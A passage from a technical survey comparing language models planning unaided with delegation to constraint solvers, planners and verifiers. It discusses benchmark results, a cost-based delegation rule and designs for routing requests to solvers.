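Most of these systems have the model write the whole translation before passing any of it to the solver. A long translation written in one go is likely to contain a mistake. Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP Solver, a system that lets the model work in small pieces instead. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to tools, released by Anthropic in 2024.

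The language model has six tools. It can add, replace or delete one item, view the current constraint model, clear it, or run the solver with a time limit. An item is a small unit, such as one constraint or one variable declaration. For the open day, the language model would declare the five variables and then add the budget, the hours and the objective. After each edit, the software checks the code and either accepts the item or returns an error message. If the budget constraint used an undeclared variable f, for example, the language model could correct it at once. But the check would not catch a limit mistyped as 10,000 euros.

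The instructions therefore also tell the language model to compare the result with the original request. If the solver found a plan, the language model checks that the plan meets everything the user asked for. If the solver found the problem infeasible, the language model checks that every constraint it wrote has a basis in the request, since one invented constraint can make a solvable request look impossible. A second language model then repeats this review. It receives the request, the constraint model and the result, but not the conversation that led to them.

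Szeider ran 20 problems five times each with Claude Sonnet 4, and all 100 answers were correct. An infeasible university timetable used about four times as many tokens as a feasible one, presumably because the model kept revising its constraints before concluding that no timetable existed. The problems were of low or medium difficulty, and several were well-known puzzles. Since every final answer was correct, the experiment also provides little evidence of how well the reviewer catches errors.

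Szeider's later system, CP-Agent, gives the language model a single tool for writing and running Python code that calls a constraint library. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved all 101 problems in the CP-Bench benchmark, where the best fixed workflow solved about 70%. Its instructions are under 50 lines long, and an 800-line version did no better. This suggests that stronger models need much less of the hand-written preparation that Hao and colleagues did. But Szeider's group had first clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions, and ordinary requests are not clarified in advance.

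Editing item by item also suits users who change their minds. *Trip+* (2026) reports that recent models often lose track of a traveller's earlier wishes as a conversation goes on. A constraint stays in the constraint model until it is deleted, so the budget limit still applies if the organiser later rules out outdoor activities.

A correct constraint model can still take too long to solve. If a delivery company has two identical vans, swapping their routes changes nothing, but a solver may search both versions unless a constraint rules one out. Spotting such redundancies used to take an expert. Voboril and Szeider (2026), in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, had language models rewrite existing constraint models for 15 optimisation problems. The new versions led to better solutions within the same time limit in 68.5% of 1,500 comparisons.

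### What the approach takes for granted

This approach depends on a correct translation, as Pan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both acknowledge. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that adding one sentence of constraints to a request roughly halved success, whether models wrote the plan themselves or translated the request for a solver.

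The approach also assumes that somebody can formalize the request. Szeider's example is a fair timetable, which is easy to describe in words but very hard to express as constraints. Even the organiser's table contains guesses about how many visitors each activity will attract, and the proof that 175 is the maximum holds only for those guesses. If the organiser also wants the day to feel welcoming, someone has to express that as a number. Otherwise, the solver will choose a less welcoming programme whenever its estimated attendance is five visitors higher.

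## The case for letting the model plan unaided

Translating a problem for a solver and checking the plan externally both take work, and the organiser can skip them if a model plans well enough alone. This would have been poor advice in 2023, when models planned badly, but the evidence has changed quickly. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward. The two best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each succeeded on 63.4% of tasks. Corrêa and colleagues have since found a model that solves more tasks than the best planner they tested it against.

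### The competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. These tasks are much larger than the PlanBench problems that GPT-4 failed, none of which needed more than 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

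Each model received the two PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not run code or use other tools. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any plan that passed VAL counted, however long it was.

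Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, ahead of Scorpion Maidu with 234 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. Among older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
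| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary vehicles | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban: push boxes into place | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 205 | 234 |

A long plan fails if a single step is wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of steps right would complete a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem, so on some tasks its error rate per step must be far below 1%.

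Results vary a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 45 tasks across four domains and lost by 34 across the other four. Spanner suits models well. A worker walks towards a gate and cannot turn back, each spanner tightens one nut, and a plan only has to pick up enough spanners on the way. Many planners guide their search with an estimate that ignores what actions use up, so they don't detect the problem with leaving a spanner behind until the worker can no longer go back for it. LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks. In Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles divide the work of taking samples and photographs and sending back data, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

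Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do best where the actions follow a repetitive pattern. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers. This method always works and never moves a block more than twice. The model has to keep careful track of the blocks but needs hardly any search.

Gemini's lead is also measured against each planner separately. The best planner's scores in each domain add up to 253 solved tasks, so running all three planners on every task would have solved at least that many. Adding Gemini would raise the total to at least 282, which supports using both kinds of tool more than it supports giving up either.

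### Random names

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with every action, object and relation renamed as a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245, and GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205, while GPT-4.1 solved none. Models still depend somewhat on familiar words, but the best one now depends on them very little.

Gemini may have recalled known strategies for domains it recognised despite the renaming. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by linking a grid with things to push to Sokoban, but never recognised the other four. If recall explained the scores, renaming should have lowered them more in the four domains it didn't recognise. But Gemini's total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it did not. This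 is fairly good evidence against simple recall, though Gemini could still have learned a method for, say, Spanner in training and applied it without naming the domain.

People rarely write their requests in random strings, so GPT-5's drop matters much less for someone planning an open day than for the debate about whether models really reason.

### GPT-5.2 against two planners

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, report a more lopsided result. They gave GPT-5.2 and two planners 48 problems from Blocksworld and 48 from Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, taking about 102 seconds on average. The planner OPTIC solved 22 of the Blocksworld problems and 31 of the Grippers problems, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7.

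A few more minutes per problem would probably not have helped Fast Downward much. It failed on 41 of the 48 Grippers problems. If each of those runs lasted the full 300 seconds and the seven successes took no time, the average would be 256 seconds, and the reported average is 255.8. The Blocksworld figures fit the same pattern, so Fast Downward seems to have solved a problem almost at once or not at all. The time limit also cannot explain all 26 of OPTIC's failures on Blocksworld. Its average there was only 101.4 seconds, so at least ten must have ended early for some other reason.

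The choice of planners and problems matters more. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose problems complex enough to strain the planners. OPTIC specialises in problems with durations and preferences. Fast Downward is a toolkit with many search methods, and the team does not state which one it used. That choice could easily decide the Grippers result because the objects are interchangeable. A method that must find the shortest plan wastes time on equivalent arrangements, while methods that can return any valid plan usually solve such problems easily. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, LAMA, which is built on Fast Downward, found Blocksworld plans of up to 1,194 steps. Fan and colleagues' comparison shows that GPT-5.2 is very reliable in these two domains, but showing that it beats good planning software would require testing it against a planner like LAMA or Scorpion Maidu.

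### From competition tasks to ordinary requests

The strongest argument for planning unaided is that most everyday requests are small. Someone arranging a move or a day of errands needs perhaps ten steps and will accept any plan that works. A model that can keep track of hundreds of blocks should rarely fail at this, and setting up a planner for one such request would take longer than reading the model's answer. Models have also improved so fast that a workaround built for last year's failures may no longer be worth maintaining.

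The argument applies only to the strongest models. Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller than the Gemini models above, failed most of Jiang and colleagues' 30-block problems when it planned alone. Corrêa and colleagues still see a use for planners, and suggest combining a model's ability to handle ordinary language and unfamiliar domains with a planner's guarantees.

### Budgets, deadlines and best plans

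The competition tasks leave out much of what makes real requests hard. Corrêa and colleagues did not test numeric planning, where actions use up quantities such as money, temporal planning, where actions take time and can miss a deadline, or optimal planning, which asks for the shortest plan. They write that planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

A model can settle the organiser's request by listing all 32 choices, which takes about 1,000 tokens at 30 tokens per line. With twelve activities, the list would take about 123,000 tokens, well over the limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached in the competition tasks. The model could instead use a bound like the 178.75, but its argument for the bound would have to be correct.

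In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for many Blocksworld problems where planners failed to do so within 60 seconds, but most of those problems can be solved without search. In these, no tower contains more than one of the blocks named in the goal, so the shortest plan is to uncover each of these blocks and then stack them. Removing a block takes two actions, and so does stacking one. For example, if the goal is to put one block on another, and they have three and five blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 2 = 18 actions.

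When each tower held two goal blocks instead of one, so that the order of clearing mattered, Gemini still produced a valid plan about 58% of the time. However, it found the shortest plan in only 10% of cases, down from 21%, and its valid plans were roughly 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

Extra constraints also make planning harder for models. *LexiCon* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems with temporal constraints and found that they often produced optimal plans when there were few constraints but got sharply worse as the number grew. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, a small model, on Blocksworld problems with rules such as "this block must reach the table before that one", and it solved 18% even though the problems had only three to six blocks. They did not report GPT-5.2's score on these problems, which would have been more informative. *SCHEDBench* (2026) found that thirteen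 models largely failed to write valid schedules directly when resources were limited, though it tested them without extended reasoning.

The models in the competition test also had help from VAL, which removed their invalid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, or 32%, and without VAL a user would have had no easy way to tell which of its answers were the 245 valid ones. The results therefore support dropping the planner much more than dropping the verifier.

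### The cost of planning by model

The planners ran on a single CPU core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory and solved fewer tasks than any of the three planners. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners even when they solve as many tasks.

Longer plans also take more reasoning tokens. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan when it succeeded. At that rate, a problem whose shortest plan has 1,000 steps would take about 47,000 tokens. Failed attempts tended to be among the longest, so users would often use the most tokens on unusable answers.

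A delivery company planning thousands of rounds would notice the difference, but for planning a single open day, two minutes of a model's time costs far less than paying an expert to spend an afternoon writing a domain file.

### Tests from late 2026

Some recent negative results are weak evidence about current models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested only models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan. When the models had to act one step at a time, and the first illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because the models could have planned everything first and then carried out the plan. They also recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time, but the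 competition tasks do not test this.

The more lasting finding may be that the choice of model affected success more than the prompting method or the agent design did. Elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain. This supports letting the model plan unaided, since it suggests that using a better model helps more than adding elaborate prompts or agent designs to the same model. The test included no external planners or verifiers, so it provides no evidence against them.

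Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave scheduling problems to Claude models released between June and September 2026, working as coding agents. The agents wrote their own search programs, sometimes using CP-SAT for parts of the work. For a problem with 100,000 operations to schedule on 1,000 machines, they found a schedule of 525,515 time units. The previous best was 533,080, and no schedule can take less than 522,298. An independent program checked every schedule.

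This result weakens the case for buying a commercial solver, but it doesn't show that models can plan without search software. The agents used a computer to write their own solvers, which is still delegation. For requests on this scale, an agent that can run code has little reason to work out the plan token by token.

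## The case for deciding request by request

An agent scheduling 100,000 operations needs search software, but a good model can usually plan ten errands alone. Some researchers would therefore decide request by request, using a solver or verifier only when it is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the time and money. Using one can also make the answer worse, because these tools add errors of their own.

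### How tools make answers worse

Over-delegation means using a tool when the model would have been right without it, and under-delegation means not using one when the model would have been wrong alone. Over-delegation can reduce accuracy as well as waste resources. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than without them on questions it could already answer. The paper attributes this to the extra text that tool calls add to the model's input.

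Language models can perform worse when they have access to a tool they don't need. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a related tool that the questions did not require. With the tool available, models sometimes failed to answer questions they had answered correctly without it. Adding one sentence of instructions raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also led models to skip some tool calls they needed.

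*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of running a tool from the harm of reformatting the prompt and following the calling procedure. When questions contained distracting details, the benefit often didn't outweigh the harm. Models also differ greatly in how readily they call tools, so a policy that suits one model may be wrong for another. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) included control tasks that came with tools but needed none. On these tasks, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 89 points apart, despite being about the same size.

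### The delegation rule

Suppose a model gets a fraction p of some kind of request wrong when it works alone, and a fraction q wrong when it delegates. Each error causes a loss L, and delegation costs an extra c in fees, waiting and preparation. The expected cost per request is p × L for the model alone and q × L + c with delegation. Delegation is therefore worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > c.

For example, suppose a mistake in an event plan costs 500 euros, and the model makes one in 20% of plans when it works alone and in 8% when it uses a solver. Using the solver cuts the expected loss from 100 euros to 40, which saves 60 euros per request. If an expert must first spend an afternoon on the set-up, at a cost of 200 euros, using the solver loses money on a single event but pays off from the fourth.

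Now suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time alone and 3% of the time with the solver. This could happen with small requests that the model can easily solve itself but occasionally mistranslates for the solver. Delegation then raises the expected loss from 5 euros to 15, even if the solver is free. Since p − q is negative, delegation isn't worthwhile at any value of L.

Averages can hide such cases. Suppose half of all requests are the easy ones just described, and the other half are hard ones with error rates of 39% alone and 13% with the solver. The averages are then 20% and 8%, as in the first example. Delegating only the hard requests lowers the error rate from 8% to 7%. This small improvement disappears if the system mistakes one hard request in ten for an easy one, which raises the error rate to 8.3%, worse than always delegating. When a solver helps a lot on hard requests and does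 little harm on easy ones, the main reason to decide case by case is to avoid unnecessary solver calls.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. A solver that runs out of time leaves the organiser without a plan, which is annoying, but if a plan goes over budget, the organiser may not notice until the invoices arrive. A more careful calculation would give each kind of failure its own probability and loss. It would still need error rates for similar requests, and whether a model can supply these itself would have to be tested.

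### Planning alone, then checking

A third option is to let the model plan, check the plan, and call the solver only if the plan fails. How well this works depends on how many bad plans the check misses and how many good plans it rejects.

In the first example, 100 requests produce 20 bad plans and 80 good ones. If a free check catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, it misses 2 bad plans and sends 22 requests to the solver, 18 with bad plans and 4 with good ones. If the solver route again fails 8% of the time and costs 10 euros per call, it produces 1.76 more bad plans. The 3.76 bad plans cause 1,880 euros in losses and the solver calls cost 220 euros, for a total of 21 euros per request. Delegating everything would cost 50 euros per request, and having the model plan every request alone would cost 100.

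The requests that fail the check are probably harder than average, so the solver route may fail on more than 8% of them. But even if it fails on 20%, the cost is only about 34 euros per request. A weak check matters more, because if it misses half of the bad plans, the cost rises to 57 euros and the organiser would do better to delegate every request.

When the model is wrong only 1% of the time, false alarms become the main concern. In 1,000 requests, the same check would catch 9 bad plans and reject about 50 good ones. It would still be worth using, because each request would cost about 2 euros, compared with 5 if the model planned alone. But if the check rejected 20% of good plans, the cost would rise to almost 6 euros, because so many good plans would go to a solver route that is less accurate than the model.

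The organiser's two sums should catch almost every plan that breaks a limit and almost never flag one that doesn't. The model's own checks may be much less reliable.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, developed a similar framework for tool calls in general. A model needs a tool when its score without one falls below an acceptable level. The tool's utility is the score with it minus the score without it. A call is affordable if its utility justifies its cost. When calls are limited, the best policy is to use them on the requests with the largest positive utilities.

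Need limits utility, since a model that already has a perfect score can't gain anything from a tool. Need is also easier to estimate because it depends only on the model and the task, whereas estimating utility requires predicting what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average utility over a group of similar requests is p − q, so the framework and the delegation rule agree. The rule also accounts for the loss from an error. This matters when calls are limited, because a small improvement on a 5,000-euro decision can be worth more than a large one on a 50-euro decision. The framework also includes a measurement for each request, which can reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the average.

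Wu and colleagues tested seven models with web search and a calculator. They ran every question with the tool unavailable, required, and optional. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The last column takes the better of GPT-5.5's first two answers to each question.

| Task and tool | GPT-OSS-120B: alone → forced | GPT-5.5: alone → forced | GPT-5.5: own choice | GPT-5.5: best in hindsight |
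| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing people, places and things (search) | 61 → 76 | 85 → 86 | 85 | 94 |
| Questions from real users (search) | 53 → 45 | 85 → 87 | 87 | 94 |
| Short factual questions (search) | 38 → 76 | 65 → 57 | 66 | 76 |
| Word problems with awkward numbers (calculator) | 66 → 64 | 72 → 75 | 73 | 76 |
| Multiplying several numbers (calculator) | 90 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 | 100 |
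| Squaring large numbers (calculator) | 11 → 100 | 81 → 100 | 100 | 100 |

Searching made answers worse when it returned irrelevant material. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B accurately described the colour. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about football, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

On the first task, requiring GPT-5.5 to search barely changed its average score, but choosing the better of its answers with and without search each time would have added nine points. That gain probably overstates what a good router could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers vary randomly from run to run, and the better of two answers would often beat a single one even if searching didn't help.

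The calculator is the closer analogy to a solver because it is exact but needs the model to give it the right expression. It worked almost perfectly for the strongest models on pure multiplication, but on the word problems, requiring the models to use it lowered the scores of six of the seven, and Mistral Small 3.1 fell from 52 to 28. Wu and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for both the reasoning and the call. The experiment supports deciding request by request, but it included no planner or constraint solver, so it doesn't provide error rates for planning.

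When models could choose whether to use a tool, they often chose badly. GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the multiplication problems, although the calculator improved the result on only about 1%. Most models also exceeded their budget when the prompt stated the price of each call and how many calls remained.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations when it needs a tool. Using the classifier to decide when to search raised Mistral Small's score on the first task from 70 to 79, because the model had never searched when left to choose. Using it to decide when to call the calculator lowered the model's score on the word problems from 51 to 43. The classifier picked out problems where Mistral Small was likely to need help, but the model used the calculator so poorly that more calls did harm. A router that estimates only p, the model's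 error rate when working alone, can make this mistake whenever q is higher than p.

### Routers that choose among solvers

A router is the part of a system that decides which method will handle a request. It can be the language model, a separate classifier or a fixed rule.

In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) let the language model choose the solver. The model splits the request into separate questions and labels each with a type of reasoning, which determines the solver: Pyke for chains of if-then rules, Prover9 for statements about "all" or "some", MiniZinc for constraint puzzles, and Z3 for SMT problems. The model then formalizes each question for its solver and converts the result into an answer.

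One study mixed problems from five sources, including logic puzzles and matching patients to clinical trials. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time, and the system answered 92.1% of the problems correctly. With randomly chosen solvers, it answered 29.0% correctly. GPT-4o without a solver answered 65.1% correctly, or 75.1% when the prompt included the type of reasoning.

The router has no option to leave a question with the model, and this sometimes lowered accuracy. On FOLIO, a set of problems in first-order logic, the system scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o scored 76.0% without a solver when it knew the type of reasoning. The gap was much larger for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered 12.6% of the mixed problems correctly with solvers and 60.8% when it reasoned step by step without them. It chose the right solver 97.7% of the time and failed mainly because it wrote invalid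 code for the solvers. Training on GPT-4o's formalizations raised its score with solvers to 50.1%, which was still below its score without them. The delegation rule would have kept these problems with the model.

*SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a similar router that used Llama-3.3-70B and picked the intended solver for 86.0% of 500 mixed problems. As Qwen's results show, this kind of accuracy is weak evidence that using any solver was a good idea.

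*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) prompts the model to choose one of three levels of reliance on the Z3 solver for each task. Simple or interpretive questions get only a minimal check with Z3, while Z3 does most of the reasoning on arithmetic and complex constraints.

### Deciding before the model runs

Asking a large model to choose where each request goes takes time and money, so some designs use a much smaller program. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, running the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-4-mini. The router replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 labels. For example, "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A small automaton for each category of request then reads the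 sequence of labels and accepts or rejects it. A learning algorithm builds the automata by proposing rules and correcting them against labelled examples. Arithmetic, algebra and formal logic go to exact solvers, and only word problems go to the language model.

The router classified all 100 test prompts correctly, and the system gave the right answer in 98.3% of trials. An agent that let Phi-4-mini choose among the same solvers scored 58.7%. Much of that difference arose because the router's system could write longer answers to word problems. When limited to 30 tokens, it scored 78.0%. It still got every arithmetic, algebra and logic problem right, while the agent got 95%, 76% and 59% right. The agent often failed because it never called the logic solver or wrote a malformed call. The router's solvers answered within 11 milliseconds because those prompts never reached the model.

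This is good evidence for taking the decision away from a small model when requests come in fixed formats. But each test category came from its own dataset or part of one, with recognisable wording, and hand-written rules also classified every prompt correctly. The format of a request doesn't show how hard it is. This router would classify the organiser's request as a word problem and send it to the language model, although a solver could find the best answer and prove that it is the best.

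Fixed rules can compete with a language model at routing requests when the wording shows where each request should go. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026) used text patterns to decide which mathematics problems should get a special reasoning procedure. Of the problems the patterns selected, 96.2% were suitable, compared with 98.1% of those a language model selected, and the patterns added almost no delay or cost.

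### Using confidence thresholds

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Before Solving*, use a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict which of four strategies will suit a mathematics problem: reasoning in words, writing code, using tools, or combining several approaches. They trained it on about 13,000 problems by running all four strategies on each and scoring them for correctness, quality of reasoning and efficiency. The predictor gives each strategy a probability, and fixed thresholds determine what happens next:

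- If the top probability is high and well ahead of the second, the system runs only that strategy.
- If the top probability is high but the second is close, it runs both and takes a vote.
- If the top probability is low, it runs all four and takes a vote.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the system averaged 70.7% across five benchmarks, against 61.9% for the best single strategy. Most of this gain seems to come from running several strategies rather than choosing well among them. On the school problems in GSM8K, plain step-by-step reasoning scored 78.1%, choosing one strategy by confidence scored 76.0%, and the full system scored 86.7%. On the harder MATH500 problems, the scores were 21.2%, 28.6% and 46.2%. Running every strategy when the predictor is unsure may be sensible, but it uses the compute that a router is supposed to save.

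*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested ways of choosing between Qwen 2.5-72B and a symbolic solver for planning problems. A score based only on a problem's structure predicted the model's success poorly. Setting the threshold for delegation with the help of 140 of the model's own results on the same kind of problem worked much better. But the test had no time limit, so always using the solver solved every problem, and no router can be more accurate than that.

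### A dispatcher that always delegates

*COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for operations research problems, such as planning production or routes, in which a language model acts as dispatcher. The model's prompt forbids it to solve problems itself and tells it to delegate them immediately. Delegation is therefore a fixed rule, and the model chooses only which of four optimizer agents receives each problem.

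The choice of solver can change the result. In one car-design problem with three conflicting goals, the dispatcher chose a tool that returned 100 different trade-offs between weight and safety. A rival system that used the solver Gurobi returned only the lightest design, with one safety measure at its legal limit. However, the dispatcher sent 91.1% of the benchmark problems to the same optimizer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether routing improved accuracy. They also compared COOPA only with other systems that use solvers, so their results don't include p, the error rate of a model working alone.

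The delegation rule can still use their figures to settle a different choice, between a cheap solver-based system and an expensive one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, COOPA scored 65.3% and cost about $0.138 per problem, mainly because it drafts three formalizations and picks one. A simpler system, OR-LLM-Agent, scored 61.1% and cost $0.020. COOPA costs 11.8 cents more per problem and avoids 4.2 errors per 100 problems, so it is worth the money when an error would cost more than about $2.80. It also takes 140 seconds longer, which might matter more to someone waiting for an answer.

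Always delegating is reasonable in a system that receives only optimisation problems, because whoever sends it a problem has already decided that the problem needs a solver. A general assistant also receives requests that should never go to a solver.

### Questions that no solver can settle

Most research on constraints is about models that use solvers too little. In a November blog post, *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) describes a case of overuse. A user asked a coding agent to build a tool that would flag contradictions between stored memories. A language model can do this fairly well by reading the memories and comparing them. Instead, the agent began converting them into logical statements for a solver to compare, and it spent weeks refining the system. When the user asked why it wasn't working, Claude immediately explained that this was a 130-year-old problem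 with no known solution.

A solver can easily find a contradiction between two formal statements, but deciding what the original sentences mean is hard. "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana loved the steak at Christmas" might contradict each other, or Ana might have changed her diet in January. Someone has to settle this before writing the formal statements, which leaves little for the solver to do. In the delegation rule, q stays high however good the solver is.

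Goedecke saw a milder version of the problem when building a flashcard program, where agents kept trying to sort cards by keywords instead of using a language model. One possible explanation is that most of the code models learn from predates language models, but he doubts this is enough, since agents readily use other recent software. Another is that training environments may lack access to other models, so agents get little practice in writing programs that call them, though he says he doesn't know this for a fact. He prefers the explanation that agents are not very good at software design, and that choosing a symbolic method that won't work is one of many such mistakes.

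The evidence is a few anecdotes, one of them second-hand, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it does show a mistake that a router should guard against, and most of the designs above would not guard against it. Xu and colleagues' router and COOPA's dispatcher can only choose which solver to use. The three-level prompt at least keeps Z3's role small for interpretive questions.

Many requests also mix both kinds of question, as when the organiser wants the open day to be welcoming as well as affordable. Sending the whole request to either the solver or the model would serve part of it badly. Xu and colleagues' system helps with this by splitting requests into parts. Given three unrelated problems in one prompt, it got all three right 54.4% of the time, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step. Those problems all had formal answers, so a router for ordinary requests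 would also need a label for questions that should stay with the model.

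## How often are hard constraints broken, with and without a solver at hand?

The delegation rule depends on two error rates, p for a model working alone and q for the same model with a solver. Few tests measure both on the same problems, but one from 2026 does so for twelve models.

### The same 329 problems with and without a sandbox

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 problems of 39 types. Some are puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Others concern networks, such as colouring the nodes so that no two linked nodes have the same colour. A few resemble scheduling, such as grouping golfers each week so that no two play together more than once. The model has to give a solution that meets every constraint or state that none exists. A solver had established that 228 of the problems have a solution and 101 do not, and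 it checked the models' solutions.

Each model tried every problem once without tools and once with up to eight rounds of tool calls in a Python sandbox, an isolated place to run code, with SAT solvers and Z3 installed. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly and the percentage of submitted solutions that were invalid. The second percentage is calculated from the paper's failure counts and covers only problems that have a solution.

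| Model | Correct: alone → sandbox | Invalid solutions: alone → sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 → 80.9 | 22 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 → 77.5 | 32 → 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 → 72.9 | 33 → 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 → 70.5 | 80 → 32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 → 66.6 | 25 → 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 → 62.3 | 80 → 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 → 66.3 | 45 → 29 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 → 59.9 | 22 → 23 |
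| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 → 41.3 | 26 → 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 → 36.5 | 58 → 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 → 36.5 | 44 → 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 → 31.9 | 98 → 87 |

The first six models, which the paper treats as the frontier group, gained 28 points on average. The average gain across all twelve was about 20 points. The two DeepSeek models gained very little, and GPT-OSS-120B lost three points.

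Llama's 23-point gain is misleading. With the sandbox, it got 96% of the impossible problems right but only 4% of the solvable ones, because it called most problems impossible. A program that always answered "impossible" would have scored 30.7%, almost as much as Llama's 31.9%.

The sandbox also did less to prevent broken constraints than the first column suggests. GPT-5.5 submitted 40 invalid solutions alone and 44 with the sandbox, about a fifth of its solutions either way. Its score rose mainly because it finished more answers. It hit the length limit of 16,384 tokens on 55 problems alone and on 10 with the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.7 hit the limit on 128 problems alone and on 4 with the sandbox. The test set this limit, so both models would probably do better alone with a higher one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, ran without extended thinking, rarely hit the limit, and cut its invalid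 solutions from 175 to 70 when it could run code.

GPT-5.5 still submitted 44 invalid solutions with the sandbox, which is surprising because it could have tested each one first. A correct test would have caught them all, so the model must have skipped the test, ignored the result or tested the wrong constraints.

The sandbox also cut GPT-5.5's average cost per problem from 28 to 15 cents and its average time from 175 to 91 seconds, because short programs replaced long written reasoning. This makes c negative in the delegation rule, so using the sandbox is worthwhile even when an error would cause little loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had less reasoning to replace, and its average cost rose from 7 to 17 cents.

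### Knowing that a solution exists

Models were often right that a problem had a solution but failed to produce a valid one. Pati and colleagues call this the witness gap, where a witness is a concrete solution that proves one exists. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a problem was solvable 72.0% of the time but gave a fully correct answer only 18.5% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 79.0% and 66.9%.

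Sonnet's 72.0% is weak evidence that it could distinguish solvable problems from impossible ones. Always answering "solvable" would have scored 69.3%, and Sonnet identified only 17% of the impossible problems. GPT-5.5's 79.0% understates the accuracy of its verdicts because it counts unfinished answers as wrong. Its verdict was right on 260 of the 270 problems for which it gave a usable answer.

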